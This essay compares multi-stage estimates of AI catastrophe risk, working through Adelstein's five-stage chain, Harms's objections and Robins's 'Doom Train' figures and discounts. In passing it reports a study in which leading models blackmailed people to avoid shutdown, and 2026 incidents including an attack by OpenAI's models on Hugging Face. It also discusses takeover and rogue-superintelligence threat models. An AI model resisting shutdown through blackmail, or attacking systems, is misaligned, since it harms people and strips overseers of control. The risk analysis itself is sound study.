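Adelstein uses the same arithmetic against the book. Someone who gives all five stages 90% gets an overall probability of 59%, and reaching 95% overall requires about 99% at every stage. He thinks nobody should be that sure of so many controversial claims. But this argument assumes doubts about the stages are mostly separate. If one fact about AI would settle all five, someone sure of that fact could reasonably be sure of the overall conclusion.

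### Conditioning on failed alignment

Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog makes all three mistakes that Yudkowsky found in multi-stage forecasts: updating too little between stages, neglecting alternative routes, and habitually choosing middling probabilities.

Adelstein had answered the first objection in advance, writing that he explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that had set off no alarms might still be unable to kill everyone.

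Harms replies that someone can intend to condition on the earlier stages and still fail to do so, and he sees evidence of this failure in Adelstein's reasons for optimism at stage 3. Those reasons include that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and can train it in many environments so that its friendliness carries over to new ones. But stage 3 assumes that ordinary training of this kind has already failed, so these reasons should count for much less there.

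An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training works 95% of the time and further methods work 90% of the time. Otherwise alignment is hard, and they work 20% and 30% of the time. Seen from today, each approach has a 70% chance of working, just as in Adelstein's chain. But once ordinary training has failed, there is an 89% chance that alignment is hard, so the chance that further methods work is

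0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.3 = 37%.

Stage 3 then has a 63% chance of failure instead of 30%, and the total rises to 5.5%. If Adelstein estimated his 70% from today's standpoint, using it at stage 3 misapplies the chain rule. His reasons suggest that he did so at least partly, but they don't show how much lower his figure would otherwise have been.

Harms also asks why stages 2 and 3 are separate. Adelstein could merge their two 70% estimates into a single 91% chance that people align AI one way or another, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Merging leaves the total unchanged, so the split is not a mistake, but the single figure makes the forecast easier to check because it shows how optimistic Adelstein is about alignment overall. Someone who would not give 91% if asked directly should doubt at least one of the 70% estimates.

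In the discussion under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader objected that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for all the ordinary alignment methods in use, while Harms had criticized only RLHF itself. Harms conceded that he should have checked, and added a note to his essay that much of his section on RLHF might fail. The broader meaning protects stage 2 from some of his criticism but makes stage 3 harder to defend, because if stage 2 covers every current method, stage 3 can rely only on methods that are substantially new.

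Harms raises a similar objection to the last stage. Adelstein thinks an AI might fail to take over because it would need to run experiments that it couldn't hide. But by that point in the chain, people have already failed to stop the AI, so Harms asks why it would matter if they noticed the experiments.

Harms and Adelstein disagree about stage 2 mostly for reasons unrelated to conditioning. Harms thinks current models look friendly only because they are too weak to do much damage, and that they aren't yet strategic enough to think of taking over the world. When Harms raised this privately, Adelstein partly agreed, saying it was less that the models were nice than that they "weren't agentic". Adelstein cited their niceness as evidence for his 70% estimate, so this concession should lower it.

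### Near misses and a shutdown

Harms says five things have to go right for people to be saved at stage 4. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quotes Adelstein's own remark that five stages with an 80% chance each all happen only about a third of the time. Changing the chance of a successful shutdown from 60% to 33% would raise the total to 4.4%.

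Harms is making the same kind of argument he criticises. He splits an event into five conditions and gives each a middling probability, this time to make survival look unlikely. For all five to happen 60% of the time, each needs a probability of about 90% given the ones before it. That isn't absurd, because governments that had already united to defeat an AI would have a strong reason to ban its successors. His list shows that a 60% chance requires a lot to go right, but not that 60% is too high.

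They also disagree about how people would respond to a warning. Adelstein told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be a sufficient warning. Harms expects that even an AI-made bioweapon would lead governments to shut down civilian research and then race one another with secret projects.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, treats the loss-of-control incidents of 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, as warning shots. In July of that year, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to help pace AI progress. So people do react to incidents well short of a catastrophe, but these reactions are still far from the worldwide ban that stage 4 requires. Adelstein had expected small incidents to pass without a major shutdown, so these events don't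 refute him either.

### Outside views of imagined worlds

An outside view judges a case by the record of similar cases instead of by its details. Adelstein writes that many steps in the argument for doom are quite uncertain if we take the outside view on each one. Harms calls this "nonsense" because the later stages describe very specific imagined worlds with no record of similar cases.

He illustrates this with a chain that makes catastrophe look likely. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might feel that 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving that year, given survival until then. Using 99% for every year gives

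1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The multiplication is correct, but 99% is a poor estimate of the chance of surviving the year 2093. Humanity would by then have lived through 67 years of possible disaster, which is strong evidence that the danger is low. The total risk is also extremely sensitive to differences in the yearly survival chance that few people can judge intuitively. A yearly chance of 99.9% gives a 9.5% risk over the century, and 99.99% gives 1.0%.

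Adelstein's chain has only five stages, so a habit of avoiding extreme probabilities distorts it much less. He also made the remark about outside views when explaining why he didn't defer to more worried people, not when choosing his five figures. Harms's example is therefore a good reason to reject that defence, but weaker evidence against the 2.6% estimate.

Adelstein wondered whether he could be ten to one confident that the researcher Carl Shulman's 20% estimate was unreasonable. Giving Shulman's figure 10% weight and his own 90% would raise his estimate to 4.3%. He pointed out that averaging in other people's opinions can raise a low estimate much more easily than lower it. He stayed near his original figure partly because people with high overall estimates seemed to him to hold unusual views on several questions at once. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report showed the same pattern. This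 pattern doesn't count against the pessimists if a single correct belief about AI explains it.

Harms thinks Adelstein is himself overconfident, much as Bensinger thought Carlsmith's 5% was overconfident. Some readers answered that confidence should be judged against the probability a person starts with. One of them imagined a forecast giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, which would be wildly confident even though the figure is close to 50%.

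Another comment gives an example in which one person starts at 80% and another at 0.2%, and the same evidence moves them to 99% and 5%. Both have multiplied their odds by about 25, so they agree on how strong the evidence is. In that case, arguing about individual stages would not bring their totals together, because they disagree about the starting probabilities.

### What the 2.6% leaves out

Harms lists several routes to catastrophe that bypass the five stages. People could use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible. Humans could gradually lose influence as AI outcompetes them, or give up much of what makes them human to keep up. Even if almost every superintelligence were aligned, a single rogue one might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill all life on Earth.

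Adelstein's 2.6% estimate covers only misalignment, so quoting it as his estimate of all catastrophic risk from AI is a misreading. He puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, including misuse, at about 8%, about three times as high. If the two risks are separate, his total is a little over 10%.

The rogue AI is a more serious problem for the chain because it arises in futures that the chain counts as safe. Adelstein's figures imply that people build superintelligence and align it in 0.9 × 0.91, or 82%, of all futures. If a rogue AI caused a catastrophe in even 5% of those, it would add 4.1 percentage points to the risk, more than the original total. Adelstein could reply that he counts a future as safe only if every dangerous system is aligned, but he would then need a reason to think that his 91% estimate accounts for the worst developer as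 well as the typical one.

Harms also thinks the chain tests a different claim from the book's. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die *if* anyone builds superintelligence, and they hope nobody builds it. A ban after a near miss is one way that could happen, so Harms would use just two stages: people might not build it, and if they do, it might turn out fine.

This rearrangement makes Adelstein look less optimistic. The chance of catastrophe if people press ahead, with nobody willing to shut the AI down, is

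0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%.

Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe, given that superintelligence is built, below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Dividing Adelstein's 2.6% by his 90% chance of building it gives 2.9%, which is below that threshold, while the 7.2% figure is above it. Both figures come from the same five inputs. They differ only in whether a last-minute shutdown counts as a reason building superintelligence is safe or as a decision to stop building it.

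### The conjunction fallacy as a defence

Adelstein's other defence was that people also make the opposite mistake, often committing the conjunction fallacy by failing to multiply probabilities when an argument requires it. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. He adds that Yudkowsky warned that people who know about the conjunction fallacy are especially likely to commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

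Both errors occur, so we can't tell from them alone whether this total is too high or too low. The spinner experiments support multiplying when the inputs are sound, but Harms mainly objects to the inputs.

One reader defended the structure of the chain, arguing that doom requires several things to go wrong, so one thing going right is enough for survival. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, thought that arguments like Adelstein's almost never work in complex domains, but he admitted that he could not identify the problem with the stages when he debated Adelstein. According to Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Adelstein still defended his figure in that debate, released in February, and the two again disagreed about alignment by default.

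### The Doom Train

Shapira has his own list of eleven claims, the "Doom Train". He thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must get off the train by accepting at least one of them. Robins, then a mathematics student, debated him in June 2025 and afterwards gave probabilities for all but the last claim, that AI doomerism is bad epistemology. He treated the claims about safe development and manageable progress as one, asking whether people could identify a misaligned AI and stop it in time.

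| Claim, or result | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
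| Aligning superintelligence is tractable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Once people solve alignment, they will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| *Doom from misaligned AI* | 18.5% | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| *Doom because there is no peace* | 12.2% | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| *Total before discounts* | 30.6% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| *Published estimate* | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

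The claim about peace adds a second route to doom. Misaligned AI causes doom only if every other claim fails, but futures where AI is aligned or harmless still have a 20% chance of doom. Including this second route reproduces Robins's published totals. In the first version, it contributed two-fifths of the risk, which simply multiplying the failure probabilities would have missed.

The two early estimates, 2.76% and 3.38%, come from the same article. Eleven days after publishing it, Robins revised the sixth row of the table, cutting the probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. He made the change after reading an Anthropic study in which leading models would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. The total before discounts rose to 37.5%, and he changed the article's title to match.

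Adelstein had discussed the same experiment but barely changed his estimate, because later work by Google DeepMind suggested that the models were confused about what they were supposed to do. This disagreement about evidence has a large effect on the total. The next table shows the effect of roughly fitting Robins's 2026 figures into Adelstein's five stages and substituting them one at a time.

| Stage | Adelstein | Robins, 2026 | Adelstein's total with Robins's figure |
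|---|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligence | 90% | 94% | 2.7% |
| It isn't safe by default | 30% | 64% | 5.5% |
| Further alignment methods fail | 30% | 80% | 6.9% |
| People don't stop it | 40% | 70% | 4.5% |
| It can and does destroy or disempower humanity | 80% | 98% | 3.2% |
| All five | 2.6% | 32.9% | 32.9% |

Robins started with a longer list of reasons for survival and still got a risk nearly 13 times as high as Adelstein's, so the number of stages alone can't explain Adelstein's low total. The two alignment stages together account for a factor of 5.7 of the difference, so a debate between Robins and Adelstein would be most useful on those stages.

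### Discounting the total

Robins called the 37.5% his "inside view", meaning what he would believe from the arguments alone. It seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three numbers:

- 0.75, because people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong.
- 0.2, because superforecasters in a 2023 study put the risk at only 0.12%.
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed.

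The product of the three is 0.09, and 0.09 × 37.5% gives 3.38%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how likely some evidence would be if a claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Shapira explained to him in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, but Robins had mistakenly multiplied the probability. By his method, someone who was certain of doom would end up at 9%. The correct calculation converts 37.5% to odds of 0.60, multiplies by 0.09 to get 0.054, and converts that back to a probability of 5.1%.

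Shapira also pointed out that multiplying the factors assumes they are independent. Superforecasters presumably know that past predictions of doom have failed and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their low estimate may already reflect both. If it fully does, only the factor of 0.2 should apply, and the result is 10.7%.

Some of the factors also drew objections. Shapira argued that humanity's survival so far is no evidence either way, because people would find that humanity had never gone extinct whether or not it was about to. Robins agreed that it wasn't a proper Bayes factor. Past predictions of doom may still reveal something about how easily people believe such stories, but they can't justify a precise discount. One reader who worked in government thought Robins greatly overestimated what officials know about emerging risks, and would have dropped that factor altogether.

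The superforecasters' 0.12% estimate had problems too. Peter Wildeford, who took part in the study, thought people misread the result, because many of the sceptics expected AI to be enormously important and doubted only that it would cause literal extinction. He put doom at 20–30% but literal extinction below 5%. A reader who checked the study's definition found that it also covered an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. It still left out futures in which people survive without power. The reader also noted that the study had deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical about AI risk.

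One commenter noticed that the discounts determined the answer far more than the eleven claims did, and suspected that Robins might have chosen different discounts if his chain had given a different total. Before he started, Robins had believed that the risk was between 1% and 5%. He told Shapira that he had reached this intuition by thinking about the same three considerations. If so, the match between his intuition and his result was not independent evidence for either. By the end of the debate he had revised the factors and changed his estimate to 8%.

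Correcting a chain for bias requires some evidence of which way it is biased and by how much. Robins discounted the total for bias because it was surprising. Harms, looking at a similar list of safeguards, thinks such lists make the risk look too low, which would call for an upward correction. Neither could point to earlier chains with known outcomes that would settle the direction or size of the correction.

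### From 3.38% to 17.42%

A year later, Robins called his earlier discounts "completely wrong". He dropped the first factor because of the selection effect Shapira had described, and because leading scientists are now giving the warning too. He dropped the third because developers may go ahead with something they consider dangerous, either for its benefits or because they can't stop alone, and because many of them have since spoken out.

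His views on the claims had changed less. Expecting AGI sooner raised the total before discounts from 37.5% to 42.0%, and losing confidence that intelligence brings moral goodness raised it to 46.9%. He also became more hopeful that people will stop a misaligned AI, which lowered it to 42.2%. His old discounts would have reduced this to 3.8%, so his new views on AI account for only about 0.4 percentage points of the rise in his published estimate.

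For the superforecasters, he replaced the multiplier with a weighted average. In a 2026 survey, their median chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. Robins gave this a weight of 60% and his own total 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

He lowered the superforecasters' weight from 80% partly because they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. That miss is only weak evidence about how well they forecast whether people can control AI. The average also combines forecasts of different events, since an AI could take power permanently without killing a tenth of humanity.

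Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. The choice of averaging method matters more than all his changes to the eleven claims. With the same weights, the geometric mean of the odds, which Bates preferred, gives 4.9%.
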